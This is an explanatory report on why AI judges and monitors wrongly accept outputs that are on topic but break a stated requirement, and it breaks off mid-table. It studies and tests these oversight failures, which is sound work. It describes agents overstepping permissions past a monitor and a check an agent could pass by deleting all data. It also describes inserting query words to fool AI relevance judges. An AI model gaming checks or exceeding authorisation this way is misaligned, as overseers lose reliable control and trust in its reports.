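# Overseers that check relevance instead of the requirement

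## What an overseer decides, and the error in question

An overseer is a person or a model that accepts or rejects the output of an AI system. Its verdict can determine whether a company publishes an answer, whether a training run rewards the model that wrote it, or whether an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, runs a command on someone's computer. An overseer can wrongly accept an output because it is on the right subject, without testing whether it is the right kind of thing and meets the conditions stated in the task. This error can be called association-based verification.

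More and more overseers are models, mainly because people are slow and expensive. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) starts from the fact that expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while a language model produces ratings quickly and cheaply. In software, there is too much code for people to read carefully. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was reviewing every pull request (a proposed change to a body of code) inside the company and more than 100,000 outside ones a day.

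People are also less careful than the phrase "human review" suggests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. The gap is still very large, and it grew as sessions went on. After fifty or more requests, the testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands.

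A judge is a model that grades finished outputs. Some judges give one overall score, and others check the output against each requirement in a written list, called a rubric. A monitor watches an agent's actions as well as its final answer. In Auto-review, OpenAI's monitor for its coding agent, a separate agent approves or denies actions outside the sandbox, the closed-off area where the coding agent may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the monitor and it denied 7. A critic points out flaws and leaves the verdict to someone else. OpenAI's code reviewer is a critic that writes comments, and authors change their code in response to 52.7% of them.

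Researchers treat all this as part of scalable oversight, which has two standard definitions, both given in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. So there may be too much work to check in full, or the work may be too hard to check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, frame the problem as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol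 in production. The overseers now in daily use are simpler, with one model passing or failing another's work.

### A table of three trials

Consider an invented task. A doctor asks a model for a table of exactly three randomised trials of a particular migraine drug, published in 2020 or later, each with its sample size. The model returns this:

| Study | Published | Participants | What the researchers did |
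|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | 412 | Assigned patients by lot to the drug or a placebo |
| B | 2022 | 655 | Assigned patients by lot to one of two doses or a placebo |
| C | 2023 | 1,180 | Followed patients whose own doctors had prescribed the drug |

Study C is observational, which means somebody chose each patient's treatment for a reason. That reason, such as worse headaches or better insurance, may explain the result. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups should differ in little else.

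A requirement is one condition that the output must meet; many papers call it a "constraint". The specification is the full set of requirements, and here there are six. The output must be a table, concern the named drug and have exactly three entries. Each entry must be a randomised trial, date from 2020 or later and include a sample size. The requirement that entries be randomised trials is a type requirement, meaning that it specifies a kind of thing. The table breaks that requirement and meets the other five if every row counts as an entry. If only qualifying entries count, the table has two and also breaks the requirement for three. An on-topic violation is an output like this one, which is about the right subject but breaks at least one requirement.

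Now suppose the overseer asks whether the table is relevant to the request. It is relevant, because every row concerns the drug, and study C has migraine patients, a recent date and the largest sample of the three. A doctor reading up on the drug might well want to see it. Relevance is a matter of degree, and one weaker row out of three hardly lowers it. But study C meets the type requirement only if it assigned its patients by chance, and its size and date cannot make up for failing to do so. Asking whether the table is relevant is a fair test of the requirement about the drug, but it barely tests count, type, date or sample size.

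*DIALEVAL* (2026), a scheme for grading how well models follow instructions, illustrates the same confusion. It sorts requirements into content, format, style, logical and numerical ones, on the grounds that people apply different standards to each. If the instruction is to include the value 42, the response "approximately 42" passes when this is treated as a content requirement, which a paraphrase can meet, but fails when it is treated as a numerical one. An overseer that checks only for relevance treats every requirement as a content requirement.

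Zhang and colleagues show that testing the requirements themselves gives a minimum chance of catching an error. An organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The organiser picks one of J separate requirements about speakers and rooms at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, this single check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it. By the same arithmetic, a sound check of one of the doctor's six requirements, chosen at random, would catch the faulty table one time in six. More checks would improve those poor odds, but asking about relevance again would not.

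Overseers do make this kind of mistake. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each question with its own checklist of ten claims. Each answer contained a random selection of those claims. Zhu usually replaced each missing claim with a distractor, a sentence of similar length on the same sub-topic that asserted something else. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then judged which claims were present. It marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present and 0.1% of the present claims as missing. One answer explained that expansion cools the fluid in a refrigerator but never mentioned an expansion valve, and the judge credited it with mentioning one.

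The 10.4% combines gaps that held a distractor with gaps left empty, as in the refrigerator case, so it does not isolate the effect of a related sentence. The lopsidedness is still what one would expect if the overseer counts nearby material as evidence. Zhu adds that a realistic rubric would probably produce a higher overall error rate, because the claims that were present in this test appeared word for word.

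Monitors can make this error when the requirement is permission. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier that reviews the agent's actions has to decide whether the user authorised an action, "not just an action related to the user's goal". It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, or about nine. This is a small sample, but the cases came from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger. It had also found something that looked like consent, such as the instruction "clean up the PR", but had not checked whether that consent covered overwriting the project's history. As with the doctor's table, the evidence was relevant but did not settle the question.

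*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines a closely related error, salient-constraint checking, in which the overseer tests only the most prominent requirement and accepts if that one holds.

### Counting the errors

An overseer can err in two directions. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, a study of automatic checks on the work of agents, define a rate for each:

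- false accept rate = violating outputs that the overseer accepts ÷ all violating outputs
- false reject rate = compliant outputs that the overseer rejects ÷ all compliant outputs

Neither the false accept rate nor the false reject rate means much alone. An overseer can get the first to zero by rejecting everything, or the second to zero by accepting everything, and it is useless either way. The right balance depends on the job. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate many false alarms from the checks they use in training, where the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. In the code reviewer that users see, they miss some real mistakes to keep false alarms down, because users bypass a tool that raises too many.

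Papers often report these rates as "false positives" and "false negatives", but they disagree about what "positive" means. For Anthropic, a false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocked, which is a false reject. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), it is a failed run that the verifier credited with success, which is a false accept. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice of positive class arbitrary and treats violations as positives in its first case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats correct responses as positives. A reader who assumes that "false positive rate" means the same thing in every paper can therefore get its meaning backwards. This report gives all rates below as "false accept" or "false reject" rates because those terms keep the same meaning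 throughout.

Suppose the doctor's hospital generates 1,000 such tables, 200 of which violate the specification, and a judge has a false accept rate of 40% and a false reject rate of 5%. These figures are invented.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Compliant | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The hospital receives 840 accepted tables, and 80 of them, or 9.5%, violate the specification. Without the judge the share would have been 20%, so the judge roughly halved it. The judge also rejected 40 good tables. The 9.5% depends on how many of the incoming tables are bad. If 500 of the 1,000 were bad, the same judge would accept 675, of which 200, or nearly 30%, would violate the specification.

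Summary figures can make this judge look better than it is. It judges 880 of the 1,000 tables correctly, an accuracy of 88%, but a judge that accepted everything would score 80%. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violating outputs rejected and the share of compliant outputs accepted. This judge's balanced accuracy is 77.5%, compared with 50% for a judge that accepts everything.

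The judge also distorts measurements of the system that it grades. It passes 84% of the tables when 80% deserve to pass. Lee and colleagues give the general relation. With θ for the true share of compliant outputs, a for the false accept rate and r for the false reject rate,

expected pass rate = (1 − r)θ + a(1 − θ),

which is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.84. Anyone who knows a and r can run this backwards: (0.84 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4 − 0.05) = 0.8. The correction recovers how many tables are bad. It does not help to find them. Comparisons between systems suffer too, since the judge shrinks every true difference by the factor 1 − a − r, here 0.55. If a second system produced 300 bad tables per thousand, ten percentage points more than the first, the pass rates would differ by only 5.5 points.

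For association-based verification, the 40% false accept rate can be misleading because it is an average over whatever violations were in the sample. Suppose 120 of the 200 bad tables were about the wrong drug and 80 were on-topic violations like the one with study C. A judge that checks only the subject would reject all 120 and accept all 80. Its false accept rate would be 40% overall but 100% on the on-topic violations, which are the ones that matter here.

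Coverage has two senses. Requirement coverage is the share of requirements that a given kind of check can settle. If a short program can settle four of the doctor's six requirements, its requirement coverage is two thirds. Verdict coverage is the share of outputs that the overseer accepts or rejects, rather than passing them to someone else for review. Error rates that leave out the undecided cases can make an overseer look more accurate than it is. In Zhu's experiment, the judge gave usable verdicts on 180 of 210 answers, a verdict coverage of 86%. It was wrong on 4.72% of the individual verdicts it gave on those answers, and counting every missing verdict as an error would raise that to 18.3%.

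### Errors that look similar

Everything in the doctor's table may be true. Study C may exist, with 1,180 participants and a publication date of 2023, and a fact-checker who looked up every cell would pass it. A factual error is a different fault. If the model had given study A 4,120 participants instead of 412, the table would misreport a trial of exactly the right kind. An overseer can be good at catching one fault and poor at catching the other. Structural checks, such as a program that reads the dates and counts the rows, will usually miss a plausible wrong number.

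Judges also have biases unrelated to an answer's subject. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that they favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge model wrote them itself. Such a bias could also lead a judge to accept the doctor's table, because it is tidy. To distinguish these biases from the error of checking relevance instead of the requirement, one has to hold length and style fixed while changing whether the answer meets the requirement. Zhu's distractors come close to this, because each resembles the claim it replaces in both length and topic.

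Finally, the specification may be wrong. Perhaps the doctor wanted trials of the drug as a preventive and forgot to write that down. An overseer that accepts three randomised trials of the drug as a treatment for attacks already under way has then applied the specification correctly, even if the table is useless to the doctor. A requirement can also fail to reach the overseer. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an agent whose prompt told it to repair a set of accounts and forbade it to delete rows. The automatic check tested whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty set of accounts passes both tests, so an agent could have succeeded by deleting everything. The check applied its two conditions correctly, but nobody had included the rule against deleting rows.

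## Measuring relevance and what it leaves out

Some overseers are designed to check relevance. They are common in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up passages in a collection of documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. The people who run such a system rarely have a correct answer for every question users ask, so they want scores that don't require one. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) proposed three such scores. One of them, answer relevance, is now common enough that the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it.

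### The answer relevance score

The score works backwards from the answer to the question:

1. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering.
2. An embedding model turns each of these questions, and the user's real question, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions.
3. A program takes the cosine of the angle between each invented question and the real one, which is 1 when they point the same way, and averages the results.

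With q for the real question and q₁ to qₙ for the invented ones,

answer relevance = (1/n) × [sim(q, q₁) + … + sim(q, qₙ)].

The Ragas documentation page *Response Relevancy* gives the default n as three. In its worked example, a user asks when the first Super Bowl was, the system gives the date, and the answer scores 0.92. A wrong date would probably score about the same, because the invented questions would still be about when the first Super Bowl was. Es and colleagues state that the score does not measure factual accuracy. It is meant to detect incomplete or padded answers. If the user asks where France is and what its capital is, and the answer gives only the location, the invented questions will all be about location and the score will drop.

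The doctor's table of migraine trials, for example, has the observational study C in its last row. The model that generates the questions is given the table but not the request. It might write "Which recent studies have tested this drug for migraine, and how many patients took part?" If a third randomised trial replaced study C, it might write the same question with "randomised trials" instead of "studies". Suppose the compliant table scores 0.89 and the faulty one 0.86. These figures are invented, but one would expect a gap of that size from changing a word or two in a long question. *Evidence and relevance checks for Rasa agent replies*, Rivera's tutorial for a chatbot toolkit, uses a threshold of 0.7 as an illustration, and both tables clear it. A threshold of 0.88 would separate them, but it would also reject good answers that happened to produce differently worded questions.

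The doctor's conditions get lost at two points. The model that generates the questions cannot distinguish the features of the table the doctor asked for from the accidental ones, so "exactly three" and "2020 or later" may never appear in its questions. Any condition that does appear is then combined into a single number with the rest of the sentence, which is mostly about the drug and migraine.

The faulty table can even score higher than an honest reply. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which copies the Ragas method, sets the score to zero when the model flags every generation as noncommittal. If only two suitable trials exist and the system says it cannot supply the table, that reply may well score zero.

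Es and colleagues compared the score with human judgement. For questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, they had ChatGPT write one ordinary answer and one deliberately incomplete answer, and asked annotators which was more relevant. The score agreed with the annotators 78% of the time, compared with 52% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. This is decent evidence that the score can detect a missing part. But the test did not pair a good answer with one that was complete but of the wrong kind, so the 78% has little bearing on study C.

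Agreement with human ratings can also mislead when a test covers only one system. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared scores from four toolkits with two people's ratings of one system's answers to 96 questions. One score, meant to measure how well the system retrieved documents, had a correlation close to 0.7 with the ratings of the final answers. Brabant finds it implausible that retrieval quality alone explains this, and suggests that the score may partly have tracked how easy each question was. A score that measured only the difficulty of questions would also correlate with human ratings, even though it would give every system the same mark. A strong correlation in a test of one system therefore doesn't establish what a score measures, although a weak one can rule the score out.

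### Models that label search results

A language model can also judge relevance directly. Search researchers have long paid people to label passages for relevance, and they increasingly use models instead. The usual scale runs from 0 to 3, and only 2 and 3 count as relevant. A passage that seems related to the query but does not answer it gets a 1. A judge using this scale therefore already has to check whether the passage contains at least part of an answer, as well as whether it is on topic.

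In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) had nine models label 4,222 passages, 33% of which assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already labelled relevant. With the plainest of three prompts, Cohere's Command-R+ labelled 84% relevant and OpenAI's GPT-4o 32%. The published figures imply that Command-R+ accepted about 77% of the irrelevant passages and GPT-4o about 15%. GPT-4o's total was still close to the assessors' because it also rejected about a third of the relevant passages, while Command-R+ rejected about 1% of them.

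The passages that models wrongly accepted tended to contain more of the query's words than those they rightly rejected (81% against 71% for GPT-4o). To test whether the words themselves caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues built nonsense passages from 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English. They also gathered real passages that both the assessors and the model under test had judged irrelevant. They then inserted either the whole query or its individual words at random positions in each passage. Neither insertion makes a passage answer the query, so the correct label is always 0.

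When the whole query was inserted into nonsense passages, GPT-4 with the plain prompt labelled about 26% of them "perfectly relevant". Scattered query words misled it less often. On real passages it made more mistakes, but they were milder, mostly a label of 1. Most of the other models also made such mistakes, to varying degrees, but GPT-4o was highly resilient, particularly on nonsense. Overall agreement with human labels only partly predicted performance on these tests. The plain prompt, for instance, did well on agreement but was much more vulnerable than the other two prompts. All nine models date from 2023 or 2024, so the 26% figure is weak evidence about current models.

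Inserting a query into a passage changes its wording and may also change what it appears to be about. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these two effects separately on four small open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B. They took passages that both human assessors and the model had labelled irrelevant and added one of three versions of a sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the versions and their effects were as follows.

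| What the sentence shares with the query | Added sentence | Labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | Orange cyprinids keep getting bigger throughout their lives (paraphrased) | Mostly 1 or 2 for most models, rarely 3 |
| Words only | The terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping (paraphrased) | Gemma: much as for meaning only. Qwen: mostly still 0 |
| The whole query | "do goldfish grow" | Gemma: mostly 3. Mistral and Qwen: fairly robust |

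The meaning-only sentence answers the question, so a passage containing it deserves a higher label. Gemma therefore gave its top label more readily for repeating the question than for answering it. Mistral and Qwen were the largest of the four models, but they also come from different developers, and four models are too few to tell whether size made the difference.

The same models also overrated ordinary passages. On the four-point scale, they gave a higher label than the human assessor in 45% to 67% of cases and a lower one in 5% to 12%. Their confidence did not reveal the errors. On one of the two datasets, Gemma's average confidence was 0.989 when it wrongly accepted a passage and 0.987 when it rightly accepted one. Yu and colleagues also asked the models to choose between a better and a worse passage, showing each pair in both orders. On 24% to 45% of pairs, the models' choice changed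 with the order, so they often failed to tell the two passages apart. They chose the worse passage both times on only 4% to 10% of pairs.

Shared words are probably not the main cause of false accepts on ordinary documents. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, used Wikipedia articles from INEX, a research initiative whose assessors had highlighted the relevant text in each article. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly accepted about 70% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100. The probability it gave to "relevant" was only weakly correlated with BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document's words match a query, with rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 on the two years of data. Saha and colleagues read this as contrary to the findings of Alaofi and colleagues.

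The two results are compatible. The insertion experiments show that query words can cause a false accept, while the INEX correlations suggest that differences in wording explain little of which real articles Llama accepted. The correlations cover one small model, and all the articles had already ranked highly in search, so there was less variation in wording to correlate with Llama's decisions. Closeness of subject may matter more, or the judge may be testing only the most prominent condition. Both models made more false accepts on the articles that search systems had ranked closest to the query. Llama's false accept rate fell from about 70% in the top 100 to just over 50% at ranks 700 to 800, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from just over 20% to about 12%.

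Not all judges lean towards accepting. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini rejected between 28% and 43% of the relevant INEX articles. Replacing a lenient overseer with a stronger model may therefore exchange wrong acceptances for wrong rejections.

### Retrieval that ignores "not" and "except"

Adding "not" to a request can reverse its meaning while leaving its subject and nearly all its words unchanged. The NevIR benchmark tests whether retrieval systems handle negation. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, such as "the box is locked" and "the box is unlocked", and two queries, one fitting each document. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. A system that responds only to the subject can score lower than that, because it will tend to rank the same document first both times and so get only one of the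 two queries right.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, ran the benchmark on older and newer systems. This is a selection of their results:

| System | How it compares query and document | Items right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Counts shared words, giving rare ones more weight | 2.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Embeds each separately | 16.2% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Embeds each separately | 22.6% |
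| Guessing | – | 25% |
| GritLM-7B | Embeds each separately | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Reads the query and a document together | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Reads the query and both documents | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Reads the query and both documents | 77.3% |
| People | – | 100% |

The Ragas documentation's worked example uses the embedding model that got 16.2%, and Rivera says it is Rasa's default for answer relevance. The tasks differ somewhat, because answer relevance compares one question with another, but the result gives little reason to trust the model to tell apart two questions that differ by a "not".

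Systems that read the query and the document together did much better. Training on negation also helped, but the gain was often narrow. When Van den Elsen and colleagues trained four types of system on NevIR, only one type improved on ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?"

When a system fails on such queries, the excluded material appears in its results. *CoDeR* (Yin, Tang and Du, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel, away from noisy nightlife. A review complaining about noisy nightlife shares more with that query than a review praising the soundproofing. On ExcluIR, BGE, a widely used embedding model, put a document that broke the exclusion among its top two results for 96% of queries. A doctor who adds "no observational studies" to a request may likewise push observational studies up the ranking.

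Yin and colleagues propose scoring compatibility separately from topic. They trained a second embedding model on sets of one query and two on-topic documents, only one of which satisfied the query. Their system discards documents with low compatibility and ranks the rest by a weighted average of the two scores. On ExcluIR, documents that met the condition and documents that broke it had overlapping topic scores, but their compatibility scores separated them. The share of queries with a violating document in the top two fell from 96% to 45%, compared with 51% for the best earlier method. Yin and colleagues trained on other queries from the same benchmark, and they warn that conditions involving numbers or dates may need a different signal. *E-SENS* (2026) takes a lighter approach, leaving the embeddings unchanged and lowering the scores of documents that match what the query excludes.

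Embeddings also struggle when the reversal is in the document and the query contains no "not". For *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model reverse one claim in each document, producing 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. In one, a sentence predicting that a child's white blood cell count would return to normal became one reporting that it often remains elevated. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, two recent embedding models scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, close to chance, and the typical difference in score was tiny. BM25 preferred the original in 84%, but it only matches words, so this does not show that it handles negation. TF-IDF, another word-matching method, got 2% on NevIR. Some of the edits also failed to reverse the claim. Two people checked a sample, and one judged that only 58% of the edited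 documents had stopped supporting the original claim, while the other put it at 88%.

### Citations on the right subject

A citation can be on topic without supporting the claim. Suppose the model adds a sentence under the doctor's table claiming that the drug prevents more migraines than a placebo does, and cites study C. Study C is about the right drug and the right illness, so the citation would pass a relevance check. But study C had no placebo group, so it cannot support that comparison. Abrishamchian and colleagues describe work on factual evaluation as requiring explicit support for each claim, not just a shared topic.

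The faithfulness score that Es and colleagues proposed alongside answer relevance is a check of this kind. A model splits an answer into short statements and checks whether the retrieved passages support each one. The score is the share of statements that are supported. In the Wikipedia test, it matched annotators' judgments of which of two answers was more faithful 95% of the time. That test was fairly easy, because ChatGPT had been given the Wikipedia text for one answer and not for the other. Telling study C from a placebo-controlled trial is likely to be harder.

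Faithfulness also does not measure whether a citation is correct. A statement passes if anything in the retrieved passages supports it, even when the answer cites a different document. An overseer checking citations has to compare each claim with the source cited for it. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), a framework for evaluating answers drawn from text, images, audio and video, has a separate measure for this, CiteF1, which scores how well citations support the small claims they accompany.

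Averaging can also hide an unsupported claim. Rivera points out that an answer with two statements can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, so a threshold of 0.8 requires support for both. By the same arithmetic, an answer with ten statements can include one unsupported claim and still pass with a score of 0.9. If that claim is the one about the placebo, the doctor may act on it.

Rivera recommends running a support check and a relevance check on the same answer, because the support check catches confident false claims and the relevance check catches accurate answers that avoid the question. The doctor's original table can be on topic and true in every cell, so it would pass both checks, but neither tests whether each entry is a randomised trial.

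### Where a relevance score belongs

Relevance scores help catch answers that dodge the question or drift to a neighbouring one. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, calls such non-answers the most common failure in question-answering systems, though it gives no figures. Because the score doesn't require a correct answer, a team can run it on a sample of live traffic and look for a drop after changing a prompt or a model. Rivera warns that old thresholds do not carry over when the judge or the embedding model changes, so the team should set a new one each time.

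Langfuse recommends marking refusals as irrelevant, even when refusing was right, and counting them separately. The separate count is needed because a team that looked only at the relevance score could end up rewarding its system for padding a table with study C instead of reporting that it had found only two trials.

A low relevance score is a better reason to reject an output than a high score is to accept one. The stronger models that Alaofi and colleagues tested were right 82% to 98% of the time when they labeled a passage "not relevant", and 39% to 69% of the time when they labeled one "relevant". Part of that gap exists because two thirds of the passages were irrelevant. For the doctor's table, a relevance check can reasonably settle only the requirement about the drug. It should not be used to certify that the table meets the other five requirements, that the figures are true, or that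 a citation supports its claim. Checking those requires a program, or a judge that is given each requirement.

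## Testing a judge with outputs that keep the topic and break a requirement

Only outputs that stay on topic but break another requirement can show whether a judge checks anything beyond the topic.

### Building the test set

The easiest way to get such outputs is to edit good ones. For the doctor's table of migraine trials, the procedure goes like this:

1. Start from a table that meets the whole specification, with three randomised trials of the drug, all from 2020 or later and all with sample sizes.
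2. Decide which requirement is the most prominent and leave it alone. Here it is the requirement that the table be about the drug.
3. Break one less prominent requirement with the smallest edit that will do it. In the last row, replace "Assigned patients by lot to the drug or a placebo" with "Followed patients whose own doctors had prescribed the drug". Keep the date, the number of participants and the style.
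4. Make an ordinary violation from the same starting table, for example by replacing the drug with a different one.
5. Ask people to confirm that each edit breaks the requirement it was meant to break.
6. Show the judge all three versions separately, in random order, and compare its error rates.

The edit in step 3 can be called a planted violation. The set needs the compliant table because a judge that rejects everything would catch every violation. It also needs the ordinary violation because a judge that accepts many planted violations may just be poor at catching violations of any kind.

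As an invented example, suppose a judge sees 200 tables of each kind. It rejects 10% of the compliant tables, and accepts 6% of those about the wrong drug and 40% of those with the observational study. The most important result is the 34-point gap between the two false accept rates, which at this sample size would be uncertain by about seven points either way. The judge's overall false accept rate, 23%, would not show this gap.

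### Why ordinary violations cannot reveal a shortcut

Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on scientific claims. The judge reads evidence and a claim, then accepts or rejects the claim. Each assertion in the claim is a requirement, which the claim meets if the evidence supports that assertion.

Write c₁ to cₙ for the things the claim asserts. Under full checking, the rule is:

accept if the evidence supports c₁ and c₂ and … and cₙ; otherwise reject.

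Logicians call this the closed-world assumption, because whatever the evidence does not support counts as false. Under salient-constraint checking, the rule is:

accept if the evidence supports c\*; otherwise reject.

Here c\* is the most salient assertion, meaning the one the evidence addresses most directly, so the reader doesn't have to combine separate facts. In practice it is the claim's main statement, which the reader can check against a single sentence or table cell.

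Existing test sets contain true claims, along with false claims that someone made by changing one prominent detail, such as a number or a name. On these claims, full checking and salient-constraint checking always agree:

- **True claims.** The evidence supports every assertion, so full checking accepts. Since c\* is one of those assertions, salient-constraint checking accepts too.
- **False claims.** The evidence contradicts c\*, so salient-constraint checking rejects. Full checking also rejects, because c\* is one of the assertions that have to hold.

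A judge that uses the shortcut therefore gets the same score as a judge that checks everything, however many claims the test contains. To distinguish them, a test needs claims whose main statement c\* is true but which also make another assertion, cⱼ, that the evidence contradicts. Full checking rejects such a claim because of cⱼ, while salient-constraint checking accepts it because it does not check cⱼ.

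A drop in accuracy on such claims shows that the judge enforces the less prominent requirements less reliably. Liu and colleagues treat the drop as diagnostic of the shortcut, which is too strong, because a judge that checks everything could also lose accuracy by making more mistakes on the harder assertions. Finding out why accuracy drops takes further experiments.

### Planting violations with a graph

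Liu and colleagues started from true claims in three existing datasets. NLI4CT has claims about reports of breast cancer trials, and SciTab and SciVer have claims about tables and charts in scientific papers, mostly from computer science. For each claim, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini built a graph of the evidence with three layers:

- five observations, each a fact stated directly in the source;
- three context statements, each combining at least two observations;
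- three interpretations, each combining at least two context statements.

GPT-5-mini then changed one context statement or interpretation to make it false, left all the observations unchanged, and wrote a new claim based on the false version. In one case, a chart showed one system well ahead of another at a particular noise level. In the new claim, the first system led by a similar margin across most noise levels. The systems, the measure and the lead at that one level were correct, but the scope was wrong.

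Another example came from a trial that admitted only Japanese women with a certain type of breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. The planted claim kept the cancer type and tumour size but said that women could enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". GPT-5-mini was instructed to produce claims that no single sentence could refute, but the line about Japanese women refutes this one, which makes it easier to judge than intended. A judge that accepted it would probably have skipped a requirement, as with study C in the doctor's table, rather than failed at a difficult inference.

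One of the paper's authors checked all 685 generated claims and kept 583. Most of the discarded claims were neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted. The checker had no clinical training, and could see the graph and knew which statement GPT-5-mini had falsified, which makes it easier to agree that a claim is false. Some of the remaining claims may therefore be defensible readings of the evidence, and a judge that accepted one of those would lose marks unfairly.

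### Results for eight models

The table shows the share of false claims each model rejected, first for the datasets' own false claims and then for the planted violations. The last column shows the share of true claims about charts that each model accepted.

| Model | Trial reports (NLI4CT) | Tables (SciTab) | Charts (SciVer) | True chart claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% | 55.9% |
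| GPT-5-mini | 91.1% → 84.7% | 92.0% → 82.5% | 84.5% → 73.4% | 78.4% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% → 76.8% | 88.0% → 77.0% | 87.8% → 63.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1% → 73.4% | 81.0% → 67.0% | 59.2% → 50.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% → 82.3% | 91.5% → 83.5% | 90.6% → 76.1% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% | 52.6% |
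| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% → 84.7% | 90.5% → 87.5% | 91.1% → 85.9% | 52.6% |

Every model rejected fewer planted violations than ordinary ones on every dataset. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash's false accept rate rose from 12.7% for ordinary violations to 39.4% for planted ones. On trial reports, rejection rates were 5.4 to 14.2 points lower for planted violations, according to the paper's table (its text gives 3.0 to 12.7). With about 200 claims of each kind, the drops of two or three points for GPT-5.4 and the Claude models on SciTab could be chance, but Gemini's 26.7-point drop on charts is too large for that.

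The eight models still rejected between 51% and 91% of the planted violations. A judge that always stopped after the main statement would have rejected none, so the models take this shortcut only some of the time, if at all. Stronger models have since replaced all eight, and GPT-5.4, one of the strongest tested, had some of the smallest drops.

Larger models did better, but the gap between ordinary and planted false claims remained. The largest model tested from Qwen3, a family of open models, has 32 billion parameters. It rejected 93.6% of ordinary false claims about trials and 73.4% of planted ones.

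The gap also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. On SciTab, with no randomness, the smallest Qwen3 model rejected 86.5% of ordinary false claims and 27% of planted ones. At a temperature of 1 the gap disappeared, because the model's reasoning wandered and it sometimes rejected claims by accident. Tests of small judges should therefore include a low temperature as well.

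Planted claims tend to be longer than ordinary ones, but length is unlikely to be why they were harder to judge. When Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each dataset in a longer, more formal style, the models rejected them about as often as before.

Claims that combine several facts may simply look more convincing, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. The models also accepted more *true* claims of this kind than ordinary true claims, so part of the drop may be a general readiness to accept such claims, correct or not. A test set can control for this by including compliant outputs written in the same way as the violating ones.

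### Why the models accept planted violations

A judge might accept a planted violation because it missed the facts that refute it, or because it found them but didn't combine them. To distinguish these explanations, Liu and colleagues gave the eight models parts of the original, correct graph along with the source.

| What the model received with the source | Effect on the share of planted violations rejected |
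|---|---|
| Observations only | No consistent help: flat on trial reports, slightly up on tables, down on charts |
| Observations and context statements | Intermediate gains |
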